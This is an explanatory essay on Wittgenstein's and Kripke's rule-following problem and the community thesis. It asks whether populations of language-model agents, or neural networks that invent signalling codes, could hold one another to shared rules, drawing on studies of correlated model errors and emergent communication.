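# Could AI agents form a rule-following community of their own?

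## Following a rule and merely behaving regularly

Philosophers of language and mind who study rule-following ask what it takes for someone to follow a rule, such as the rule for adding numbers or for using the word "green", and what makes one way of applying it correct and another a mistake. The modern discussion goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Many of his readers have concluded that nobody can follow a rule outside a community. This view, the community thesis, has stronger and weaker versions, and some of its supporters infer that a machine on its own cannot follow rules, however faultlessly it behaves.

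In Wittgenstein's best-known example, from remark 185, a pupil has learned to write out series of numbers to order. At "+1" he writes the natural numbers, and at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. As Ginsborg recounts in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, the pupil has shown that he can do this for numbers up to 1000. When the teacher then asks him to continue the "+2" series further, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil is puzzled. He thought this was what the teacher wanted, and as far as he can see he went on in the same way as before. Repeating the old examples would not help. Wittgenstein suggests that this person may naturally understand the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

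Everything the pupil wrote below 1000 fits his understanding of the order as well as it fits the teacher's. Appealing to what the teacher meant does not settle who is right, because she did not have the step from 1000 to 1002 in mind when she gave the order, and she certainly did not have in mind the step from 100034 to 100036. She meant something general, and she and the pupil disagree about what follows from it at 1000. Explaining the order in other words does not help either, because he may take the explanation as oddly as he took the order. Remark 201 states the resulting paradox. If every action can be interpreted as according with a rule, it can also be interpreted as conflicting with it, and then the words "accord" and "conflict" have no use here.

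Wittgenstein thought that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. People normally follow a sign-post without first interpreting it. They have learned to react to it in a certain way, and they can follow it only where there is an established custom of using sign-posts. In remark 199 he writes that obeying a rule is a custom, like making a report or playing chess, and that there could not have been only one occasion in history on which someone obeyed a rule. He concludes in remark 202 that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule".

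### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its most discussed form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his example, that someone has never had to add a number as large as 57. (Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so some such number exists for each of us.) She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. By "plus", he claims, she has always meant a different function, quus:

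x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

For 12 and 10 both functions give 22, and for 55 and 55 both give 110. They differ only for numbers she has never tried. The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but asks what made her word "plus" stand for addition. He also grants her a perfect memory and flawless arithmetic, so he is not raising an ordinary doubt about whether she can be sure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the reasoning is that if she cannot produce the relevant fact even in these ideal conditions, there is no such fact. It would have to pick out addition rather than quus and show why 125 is the answer she is justified in giving.

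Her past sums cannot do this, since they all fit both functions. Perhaps she had a formula or procedure in her head. To add x and y, she might count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count them all. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant quount, which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. A further rule for reading the word "count" could be reinterpreted in the same way. Wittgenstein made this point in remark 198, writing that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

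A more promising proposal is that she means addition because she is disposed to give the sum if anyone asks. A disposition is a tendency that shows itself in the right conditions, as a fragile glass would shatter if a stone hit it. Kripke's sceptic answers that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so a function that matches addition up to that point and gives 5 afterwards fits everything she would ever say. Adding that she would go on giving sums if she had a larger brain and a longer life does not help, because nobody knows what a person with such a brain would say. She might go mad. Stipulating that she would carry out her intention to add assumes that she means addition, which is the point in dispute.

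Mistakes raise a further problem for the view that dispositions fix meaning. Take a person who is disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Anyone would say that she is adding badly. But if her dispositions fix what she means, she is not adding at all, but doing something else perfectly. The underlying objection, which Kripke thought the deepest, is that a disposition concerns what she will or would say, whereas meaning addition concerns what she ought to say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that words have correct and incorrect applications, but a long dispute over whether meaning also places speakers under obligations. The example of the bad adder requires only that answers can be correct or incorrect.

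Some philosophers still defend dispositional accounts. Others hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person, which no other fact explains. Kripke called this answer desperate but conceded that it might be irrefutable. The sceptic's argument is therefore not decisive, but it weakens the common picture that a rule inside a person or device produces the right answers by itself. Wittgenstein had already attacked this picture in remark 193. He observed that people talk as though a machine's future movements were all in it from the start, and forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. An adding machine with a bent lever may show 5 for 68 + 57. What makes this an error is not anything in the metal but the fact that somebody built the machine, or uses it, to add.

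Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The training text takes the place of the past sums. In an experiment on addition, they found that models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had met in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. This resembles quus, and it is good evidence that those models had not acquired a general procedure for adding. It settles less about the philosophical question, because a sceptic could describe each model as faultlessly following some function that departs from addition at the longer lengths. Even a model whose accuracy never collapsed would have given only finitely many answers. The results count as a collapse only when measured against addition, and the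 people who ran the test supplied that standard.

Kripke's answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, is a "sceptical solution", on which no fact about a speaker taken alone makes it the case that she means plus, but ordinary talk of meaning never needed such a fact. People may properly say that Jones means plus when his answers agree with theirs in enough cases. If he slips, they correct him, and if his answers become bizarre, they stop describing him as someone who adds. Kripke shows why this practice is useful with the example of a grocer who receives a slip marked "five red apples" and hands over one apple for each numeral as he recites up to five. Buying and selling depend on grocer and customer counting in the same way. On this account, their agreement has no deeper explanation. It is part of what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities and reactions within which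 a language has its place. Critics reply that a group is no better placed than an individual to fix what is correct, but even they can accept Kripke's description of how people ordinarily decide who is adding.

### Standing on the right

Agreement alone is not enough for rule-following, because people can behave alike without following a rule. Martin Kusch, a philosopher who defends the community thesis, gives an example in *Normativity and Community*, a chapter of his *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002). On London Underground escalators, the rule is to stand on the right and walk on the left. Londoners learn it from the signs. Many tourists cannot read the signs and do not know there is a rule, yet most of them stand on the right anyway. Kusch says they act in accordance with the rule but do not follow it.

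Now imagine a city with no such rule, where most people stand on the right because they like to hold the rail with their right hand. This is a mere regularity. A film of the escalators might look the same in both cities, but somebody who stands on the left in the imagined city has done nothing wrong. A tourist who does it in London has broken a rule without knowing it. A Londoner who does it because she is tired or wants to annoy the man behind her knows that she is breaking the rule, and would understand at once why he says "excuse me".

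Kusch concludes that a rule-follower must know, on some level, both what she is doing and what she is supposed to do. She need not have the rule in mind, just as a baseball player does not recite the rules while he chases a ball. This condition is still demanding, and it is doubtful if it means that she must be able to explain herself. Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how, and he leaves open whether we should deny that they calculate. We can start with a weaker condition, that following a rule means being guided by a standard one could fail to meet. The tourist's behaviour does not meet this condition, because it fits a standard but is not guided by it.

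The words "could fail to meet" are important, because if whatever a person took to be correct were thereby correct, there would be no standard for her to meet. A standard therefore requires a distinction between what seems right and what is right. In remark 258, Wittgenstein imagines a man who decides to write "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation that nobody else could know about. When he has a sensation some days later and writes "S", he has only his impression that it is the same one. Wittgenstein says that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that the word "right" therefore has no place here. Calling up another memory is not an independent check. A traveller who is unsure when his train leaves may try to picture the timetable, but the picture can confirm his memory only if something other than his memory could show the picture to be accurate.

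The diary concerns a sensation that is hidden from everyone else. The claim that a solitary person could not follow rules even about public things, like colours or plants, needs a further step, which is harder to argue for. To make it, Kripke imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. If this Crusoe confidently calls a blue object "green", nobody is there to disagree, and if he changes his mind tomorrow, that will be one more thing that seems right to him. The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker were not persuaded. They described a Crusoe who decorates his walls with a repeated pattern of a dash and three dots, notices that he has painted four dots, shows annoyance, checks his master pattern and rubs one dot out. It seems natural to say that he has found a mistake. Meredith Williams, who takes the communitarian side, answered that nothing in his situation distinguishes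 correcting a mistake from changing the rule or making an exception to it. Her answer seems right about a single episode but is less convincing about a man who returns to the same pattern for years, and philosophers remain divided over the case.

Other people can object to an answer that still seems right to the person who gave it, and her confidence does not remove the objection.

### From one machine to many

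A large language model by itself only continues text. It becomes a language-model agent when other software gives a running copy of it text that describes a situation and records what has happened so far, and then treats the model's output as an action. The action may be a message, a move in a game or a command to a computer. A population is a set of agents that interact, so that what one agent writes can become part of the text another receives. The agents may all be copies of the same model and differ only in the text they have received. Calling them a population does not imply that they form a community.

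Barman and colleagues write that an ongoing practice holds a human speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A benchmark cannot respond to a new case or take part in a dispute about an old one. Agents in a population can at least produce replies to one another, and these replies can alter what the others do next. If a lone machine fails to follow rules because it lacks a community, could many machines form one?

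Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein himself thought that rules need a community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* says that the reading on which language must be actually, and not just potentially, social is usually called the "community view". Baker and Hacker reject that reading. They take Wittgenstein's talk of customs to require that a rule be followed on many occasions, but not by many people. The wording of remark 199 supports them, since it rules out a rule that someone obeyed only once. In remark 243, Wittgenstein even imagines human beings who speak only in monologue and give orders to and blame themselves. Kusch believes that Wittgenstein leaned towards the community view, but he defends the thesis without relying on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that Kripke endorsed neither the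 sceptical argument nor the solution, and offered both as Wittgenstein's thought "as it struck" him.

The question about machines does not depend on how this dispute ends. If rules do need a community, a population of agents is the obvious place to look for rule-following without people. If they do not, a single machine might in principle follow a rule alone, but the question would remain whether agents in a group can hold one another to a common standard or merely behave alike, like the people on the escalator in the imagined city.

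## What a community must be, and whether copies of one model can form one

Philosophers who think that rules need a community disagree about how much community rules require. Kusch sorts their views into six grades, building on an earlier list by Colin McGinn. Whether a group of machines with no people in it could qualify depends on which view is right.

| Thesis | Condition for following a rule | Defenders whom Kusch names |
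|---|---|---|
| Strongest present-tense | The person now takes part in a group whose other members follow the very same rule. | David Bloor, Kusch himself |
| Strong present-tense | The person now takes part in a group whose other members follow some rule, not necessarily this one. | Nobody by name |
| Past-tense | The person once took part in a group whose other members followed this rule or another. | Norman Malcolm, Meredith Williams |
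| Moderate | Members of an existing group judge parts of the person's behaviour to be like their own in following the very same rule. The person need not belong to the group. | Saul Kripke |
| Weak | It is possible to imagine a community whose members follow the rule. | Christopher Peacocke |
| Weakest, or individualist | Members of an existing group judge aspects of the person's behaviour to be like aspects of their own in following some rule or other. The person need not belong to the group. | Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker |

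The present-tense and past-tense theses each give only a necessary condition for following a rule, so someone could meet either condition and still follow no rule. The moderate, weak and individualist theses are each meant to give a condition that is also sufficient.

Suppose five language-model agents keep a log of repairs, with no people involved, and require every entry to have a date. One agent corrects a spelling mistake in an old entry. When the agents adopted the rule, they did not settle whether a correction needs its own date. Kusch thinks every rule leaves such questions open. He and his wife have a rule to go running in the morning, but they could not foresee all the visits, illnesses, hangovers and Olympic broadcasts that might interfere, and they give the rule its content by deciding what to do about each. If he ran alone, whatever he decided would be correct, because his decision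 would fix what the rule was. What seems right to him can differ from what is right only if someone else can reject his excuse.

The strongest thesis requires that at least one other agent follow the dating rule now and be able to reject the first agent's decision about the spelling slip. The strong thesis requires only that the agents follow other rules together, such as one about the format of their messages. Kusch thinks this is too little. His family can correct him about their rule of going out to dinner on Sundays, but that gives him no check on a running rule he keeps by himself. Neither thesis requires the members to be human, so a group of machines could meet either condition without humans, provided its members take part in a practice together and do not merely exchange text.

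McGinn finds it hard to believe that creating other individuals could make such a difference to the first one. His objection sounds even stronger when applied to software. An operator starts a second agent, and the first becomes able to follow rules although its program has not changed. Kusch answers that this assumes rule-following is an internal feature of an individual, which is what the two sides disagree about. Not all features are internal; a woman can become an aunt because of a birth in another city. McGinn also argues that the inventor of a rule must have been the first to follow it. Kusch replies that whoever invented rugby could not have followed its rules alone. If Kusch is right, several agents could begin to follow a rule together even though none of them had followed one before.

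The past-tense thesis differs from the strongest thesis when a group comes to an end. McGinn imagines that everyone else dies while you are asleep, and suggests that you would still be able to follow rules when you woke up. Suppose that the operator deletes four of the five agents overnight. On the strongest thesis, the survivor can no longer follow the dating rule, but on the past-tense thesis it can, because it once belonged to a group that did. The earlier group need not have been human, and whether training on human text could count as past membership is a separate question. Read strictly, the past-tense thesis also makes it hard to see how any community, of people or machines, could have started, since each member would have needed to belong to an earlier one.

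The weak thesis requires only that we can imagine a community, so an actual population of agents adds nothing. Baker and Hacker complained that this condition excludes nobody, and Kusch agrees. A pocket calculator would qualify, and so would a calculator that gives 5 for 68 + 57, since we can imagine a community that uses quus. Peacocke does not seem to have held this view consistently, because he also writes that conformity with other people's practice determines whether someone is following a rule, which requires actual people.

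Individualists do not need a population either. A single agent might qualify as a rule-follower if it compared its entries with a template and added a missing date, as Baker and Hacker's Crusoe rubs out his fourth dot. Baker and Hacker say that our judgement about Crusoe does not depend on how most English speakers would react. So although Kusch mentions a group that judges when he states their view, the group seems only to recognise something that is already there.

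### Robinson Crusoe and the community that judges

Kripke's moderate thesis depends on what it means to be isolated. Kusch distinguishes physical from social isolation. Someone who works alone at home is physically isolated until she next meets other people, but she is not socially isolated, because she still expects praise or blame and makes plans that involve them. A child raised by wolves is isolated in both ways until people find it. Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe is a harder case. He grows up among people, reaches the island as an adult, and then spends twenty-six years on his own. One can regard those years as a very long interval between meetings, or as too long to count as one.

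Agents spend much of their time in such intervals, because an agent computes only while it is producing an output. An agent writing an entry for others to read tomorrow is only physically alone. Agents sealed off from people are not socially isolated as long as they deal with one another.

Kripke's own Crusoe has been alone since birth, but Kripke thinks we may still say that he follows a rule if he passes the tests we use for one another. When we describe him this way, Kripke writes, we are "taking him into our community". Kripke rules out only that an individual "considered in isolation" could follow a rule.

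If "our community" means people, then people decide whether the agents with the repair log follow a rule, and the agents' dealings with one another are at most evidence. A machine might then follow rules only as a guest in a human community. Kusch's general wording of the thesis mentions only an existing group, which leaves room for a group of machines. Machines that already followed rules could judge a newcomer, but the thesis does not explain how they came to follow rules, unless machines can start following rules by judging one another. People and machines might also reach different verdicts. For example, the agents might accept undated spelling corrections that a person reading the log would consider violations.

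Kusch thinks the moderate view is incoherent. He argues that when we want to know whether one of us is following a particular rule, we talk to him, and our central criterion is that he can explain himself. Crusoe has never talked to anyone, so he fails if we apply our usual criteria. Describing his behaviour in our terms shows only that he acts in accordance with a rule, like the tourists on the London escalators. Humphrey (1996), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language*, defends Kripke against the related complaint that he rules out even a language that merely happens to have one speaker. Humphrey replies that Kripke's critics have confused being physically isolated with being considered in isolation, and that only the second makes language impossible.

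That defence does not fully answer Kusch, who wants to know how somebody we have never spoken to could pass our tests. A better answer might be that our tests are less strict than he claims. A traveller who watches two strangers playing chess in a park will say that they are following the rules before she speaks to either of them. Kusch could reply that she assumes they could explain their moves to someone. Unlike with Crusoe, people can question language-model agents at any time and get fluent answers, so if conversation is the test, agents have a better claim than Crusoe to be following rules. But a fluent explanation may have little to do with what produced the action.

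In *The Individual Strikes Back*, the British philosopher Simon Blackburn (1984) doubts that the phrase "considered in isolation" brings in a community at all. He imagines a Crusoe, alone since birth, who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. This Crusoe can solve it on demand, perhaps with the help of diagrams, so he has a technique. Anyone who describes an island must use her community's ordinary standards, but she may still conclude that the island, considered in isolation, has a tree on it. She may likewise conclude that Crusoe was following a rule, whatever anybody thought about it. If this is right, agents that run unobserved either follow rules or do not, and a person who later reads their log only discovers whether they did.

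The comparison works only if following a rule is like being a tree, which doesn't depend on what people do. A banknote washed up on the same island counts as money because of how people elsewhere use such paper. Communitarians think following a rule is more like being money, so the example of the tree gives them no reason to change their minds.

Kloeg (2013), in *Community Rules*, accepts that meaning depends on a community but argues that Crusoe can still follow rules because he already belongs to the human one. This may explain Crusoe's case, but it doesn't show that machines can follow rules. They would need either to be admitted to the human community or to have one of their own.

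Two more recent essays on Kripke make it easier to argue that machines can follow rules. Arif Ahmed (2024), in *Considered in Isolation*, argues that no communitarian conclusion follows from Kripke's solution. Even if every statement about what someone means is false, such statements can be useful when made by or about an isolated individual. Agents would then have reason enough to describe one another as meaning something by "dated" if doing so helped them work together, as it helps the grocer and his customer. Christopher Campbell (2024), in *Communitarianism, Interpersonalism, and Individualism in Kripke's "Skeptical Solution"*, separates how much interaction a speaker needs from how far speakers must agree in what they mean, two questions that the phrase "language is social" conflates. He thinks that Kripke's solution is compatible with requiring interaction between individuals but no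 shared meanings. On that view, a group of agents might be enough even if each wrote in its own shorthand and the others had learned to read it.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

A community needs more than one member, and in many experiments it is unclear whether there is more than one. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) simulated online communities of four agents, all running on one model, as part of *KoAGE*, a test of how language models handle new Korean words. They gave the agents personas and a situation to discuss over twelve episodes but did not ask them to coin a word. Afterwards they asked each agent separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a name as shared if at least two agents gave it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol arrived at a shared name in every scenario. In 47.4% of the scenarios they reproduced the word that Korean speakers had coined, which the model had been unable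 to define when shown it alone. A shared name does not show whether the agents reached it through their conversation or whether each copy would have produced it by itself in the same situation.

In remark 265, on the remembered timetable, Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm that its news is true. If a figure is smudged in one copy, another will show what was printed, but no number of copies will reveal that the reporter got the figure wrong.

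Copies of a model can check one another in the same limited way. The software usually chooses among likely next words partly at random, so one copy may make a slip that another does not. A misleading message may also reach one agent and not the rest. A second copy can catch mistakes like these, but it will probably repeat any that come from the training all the copies share.

Suppose three checkers each give a wrong answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of questions, or about 10 in 10,000. If they always err on the same questions, all three are wrong on 10%, or 1,000 in 10,000. Suppose instead that a flaw in their common training makes all three wrong on 8% of questions, and that their remaining errors are independent. All three are then wrong on slightly more than 8%, or about 800 in 10,000, so a little independence hardly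 improves the result.

These figures assume there is a correct answer to count errors against. The dating rule may have no correct answer apart from what the agents accept, in which case what matters is whether any agent objects. If all five copies always take the same view of spelling corrections, no copy's decision is ever refused, and the difference Kusch needs between seeming right and being right never appears. Agreement alone does not disqualify a group. People who learned arithmetic from the same teacher hardly ever disagree about 68 + 57, and on Kripke's account such agreement is what makes talk of meaning possible. But one of them could still object if another gave a strange answer, and it is doubtful whether any copy would.

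Individualists have an argument that seems to support the view that copies of one model can form a community. Kusch notes that everyone in the debate agrees that a being who existed for only a moment could not follow a rule. Individualists hold that one person's life supplies enough variety, because her past and present selves can relate to each other as members of a group do. Blackburn used this comparison to argue against Kripke that if people may simply regard one another as meaning the same thing by "plus", a solitary person may regard herself as meaning what she meant yesterday. Paul Gerrans went further and suggested that a person can form a community within herself by imagining what she would do in various circumstances and counting each of these possible selves as a separate individual.

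Kusch replies that a person cannot negotiate with their past self. His family can browbeat him, persuade him with unexpected arguments, or make him give in, and he has only limited control over how the discussion goes and when it ends. But his present self has full control over any discussion with his earlier selves. He also quotes Michael Esfeld, who says that a past self cannot answer back and that an imagined person cannot give real feedback.

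Copies of a model fall somewhere between past selves and other people. If a single run of a model writes a conversation between three characters, it produces every line and determines when the conversation ends, which is very close to what Gerrans describes. With three separate runs, none controls what the others send back, and one may receive a refusal, or an argument that appears nowhere in its own text. Judged by what Kusch and Esfeld find missing in past selves, separate copies are therefore better candidates for membership.

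*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives some reason to think separate memories make copies of one model separate members of a community. In a naming game, randomly paired agents passed on meaningless labels until the whole population used the same one. When every agent was a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 and began with an empty memory, the population settled on different labels in different trials. All the copies had the same training, so training alone did not determine the label. During a game, the copies held different records of what they had heard and could give different answers at the same moment. Similarly, human twins with identical genes but different lives would count as two people.

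On the other hand, if two copies exchange memories, each will then behave as the other would have, apart from random variation, with nothing left of the agent it was before. A person given someone else's diary, by contrast, does not become that person. On this view, the copies are one model in several situations, as Gerrans's possible selves were, and talking to one another does not remove the faults they share.

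Whether copies of one model can form a community probably depends on the rule. If the rule concerns a name or format the agents have agreed on, its content is in their memories, which can differ. A copy that has seen the agreed name can object when a copy that hasn't seen it uses another, so for this kind of rule it is reasonable to count five copies as five members. If applying the rule depends on something training has fixed in all of them, such as how they add long numbers, checking one copy against another is much closer to checking a newspaper against a second copy of the same issue. A long record of corrected sums might change that by giving some copies a check that the others lack.

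### Populations of different models

Building the population from different models would not remove all shared errors, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on public test results and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If each had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so replacing weak members with better ones may make a population less varied.

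Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean that two models' errors had no linear relationship, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. For human forecasters, the paper cites correlations that are usually between 0.1 and 0.3. People also share teachers, books and prejudices, so they differ from the models only in degree, but the difference is large.

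*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. For a communitarian, this last figure matters more than the vote's accuracy, because one dissenter is enough to keep an answer from being right merely because the others accept it. But a majority vote only counts answers, so a model that had the right one got no chance to object to the rest.

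Minegishi and colleagues point out that earlier studies of conventions among language models used populations of one model, in which no agent can be more influential than another. They let different models interact instead. In their main experiment, each population had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory started full of its own model's label, so the three models disagreed completely. They ran 108 trials for each of seven families, and in every family the strongest model's label won most often, although no label was better than any other. With two models of twelve agents each, the stronger model's label won 67% of the trials for both GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5.

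Their explanation is that larger models keep more consistently to whatever label is most common in their memory. They call this "assertion strength". An agent with a strength of zero says each label as often as it appears in its memory, while an agent with a high strength says the most common one more often than that. The share of a label in what the population says then changes roughly as follows:

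growth of a label = its share × (its model's strength × its share − average)

The average is the sum of strength × share² over all the labels. For the three Gemma 4 models, Minegishi and colleagues estimated strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from the largest model to the smallest. If each label has a third of the population, strength × share is 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02. The smallest model's label is below the average, so it loses share from the start. The largest model's label gains share fastest, and gains faster as its share grows. It won 78% of the trials. The estimates come from the same runs they are meant to explain, so this agreement is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

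The results were more even when Minegishi and colleagues mixed model families. They combined three models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B, whose labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, respectively. This is only one combination, but it suggests that differences in capability matter more in this game than who built the models.

The agents in these populations are more plausibly distinct members than five copies are, because swapping two agents' memories would now change something. The agents also influence one another, and those running on a small model usually end up using a label they did not start with. But the agents are told only that players choose a label for the same thing in repeated interactions. The prompt mentions no reward or aim of agreeing, and an agent that keeps using a losing label has not broken any rule.

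## Signals that neural networks invent from scratch

Language-model agents start with a language learned from human text, while the agents in research on emergent communication start without one. Researchers give two neural networks (programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights) a task that neither can do alone and a set of signals with no initial meaning. If the networks learn to do the task, they have developed a shared code without anyone telling them what each signal should mean.

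### Two states and two signals

Most of these experiments build on a game that the American philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). In the simplest case, a sender sees whether the state is A or B and sends signal 1 or signal 2. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses between two acts, one suited to A and the other to B. Both players win if the act suits the state.

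A pure strategy is a complete plan that leaves nothing to chance. The sender has four: she can use a different signal for each state, in either of two ways, or always send 1, or always send 2. The receiver also has four, which makes 16 pairings. If the two states are equally likely, the players win this often:

| Sender's plan | Receiver: 1 as A, 2 as B | Receiver: 1 as B, 2 as A | Receiver: always A | Receiver: always B |
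|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for A, 2 for B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 for A, 1 for B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two pairings always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time. In those twelve, either the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the signal, so the act does not depend on the state.

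The two successful pairings differ only in which signal means what, and they work equally well. But once the players have settled on one, a player who switches alone cuts their success from 100% to 0%. This is why Lewis used such games to explain conventions.

Players can also get stuck without a code. If the sender always sends 1 and the receiver always acts as if the state were A, they win half the time, and neither can do better unless the other changes too. So it was an open question whether networks that learn by trial and error would arrive at a code.

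### How two networks learn a code

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had networks play a version of Lewis's game with photographs. They used 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, with 100 photographs of each. A round went as follows:

1. A program picked photographs of two different objects and made one of them the target. An existing image-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of numbers.
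2. The sender received both lists, with the target's always first. It gave each symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100 a probability, and drew one symbol at random according to these probabilities.
3. The receiver got the same two photographs in random order, along with the symbol. It compared the symbol with each photograph and picked one, again partly at random.
4. If it picked the target, both networks got a reward of 1. Otherwise, both got 0.
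5. A learning rule called Reinforce then adjusted the weights of each network separately.

In its simplest form, the rule is:

change in weights = step size × reward × the direction that makes the choice just made more probable

If the sender used symbol 7 for a picture of a beaver and the receiver picked the beaver, the sender becomes slightly more likely to use symbol 7 in a similar case, and the receiver becomes slightly more likely to respond to it the same way. After a loss, the reward is 0 and the weights don't change.

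After training, the networks succeeded in 99% or 100% of rounds of this game with every type of sender and vocabulary size that Lazaridou and colleagues tried. Some senders used only two symbols for all 463 kinds of object, roughly one for living things and one for everything else, while others used up to 58. To see what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender mostly used for them, and compared the groups with 20 human categories such as weapons and mammals. In the best case, 46% of the objects belonged to the most common category in their group, compared with about 19% for random assignment. In a second game, the players saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, so for a dog the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The networks still succeeded in 92% to 100% of rounds. For a comparable sender, the match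 with human categories rose slightly, from 41% to 45%, which the researchers took as tentative evidence that the symbols stood for concepts.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games from 100 random starting points and reached a different conclusion. They checked whether photographs that were similar for the sender were also similar for the receiver. In the first game, the correlation between the two networks was 0.98, but each network's correlation with the original image data was only 0.33. Two pictures of avocados that were much alike in the original data were dissimilar inside the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone were nearly identical. The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Networks from the first game still picked the right noise image 95% of the time, and networks from the second game 87%, compared with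 50% for guessing. When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases.

The symbols therefore seem to have expressed how the two inputs compared on some low-level property, not what kind of object they showed. Someone who saw only the photographs might have guessed that a certain symbol meant "mammal", and many rounds would have supported that guess. But it did not cover the new case of noise. Similarly, nothing the pupil wrote below 1000 showed that he would continue differently from his teacher.

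### Going on to new combinations

Researchers now routinely keep some combinations out of training, then test the code on them. This is the experimental version of asking Wittgenstein's pupil to continue the series.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, built a world of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One network, A-BOT, sees an object, and another, Q-BOT, has to name two of its attributes, such as shape and colour, without seeing it. Only Q-BOT is told which two. In each of two rounds, Q-BOT sends a symbol and A-BOT replies with one. Both networks gain 1 point if Q-BOT names both attributes correctly and lose 10 points if it does not. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the objects and kept back the rest, about 13. Random guessing would get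 both attributes right once in 16 attempts, or about 6% of the time.

| Q-BOT's symbols | A-BOT's symbols | A-BOT's memory | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | 100% | 74.4% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, A-BOT mostly ignored Q-BOT's questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols, so the code broke down on new objects. When Q-BOT had 3 symbols and A-BOT had 12, Q-BOT told A-BOT which attributes it needed, but the meaning of A-BOT's second symbol depended on its first. Individual symbols acquired stable meanings only after Kottur and colleagues cut A-BOT down to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Q-BOT then used one symbol to ask for the shape and another to ask for the colour. A-BOT's symbol 2 meant "square" in answer to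 the first, and its symbol 4 meant "red" in answer to the second. The networks could earn their reward in training without such a code, and they developed one only when the researchers had made the alternatives unworkable.

Researchers call a code like the last one compositional. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) defines a compositional code as one in which anyone who knows the symbols for a set of elements can put them together to describe a combination of those elements, even one she has not met before. The results of Kottur and colleagues suggest that a code must be compositional to work for new cases, but later experiments did not support this.

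Chaabouni, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, trained networks in settings that differed in the number of attributes and values, the length of the messages and the size of the vocabulary. They then compared success on new combinations of values with three measures of compositionality. They found a significant correlation for at least one measure in only 4 of 141 settings. They counted a correlation as significant if it had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, so three measures in 141 settings could yield about four such results even if there were no connection. Among codes that worked for more than 98% of new combinations, scores on one measure ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, where 1 would mean that each position in a message stood for exactly one attribute. High scores on that measure went with success on new combinations,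 so a compositional code seems to be enough for success but not necessary. New networks also learned compositional codes more easily than other codes.

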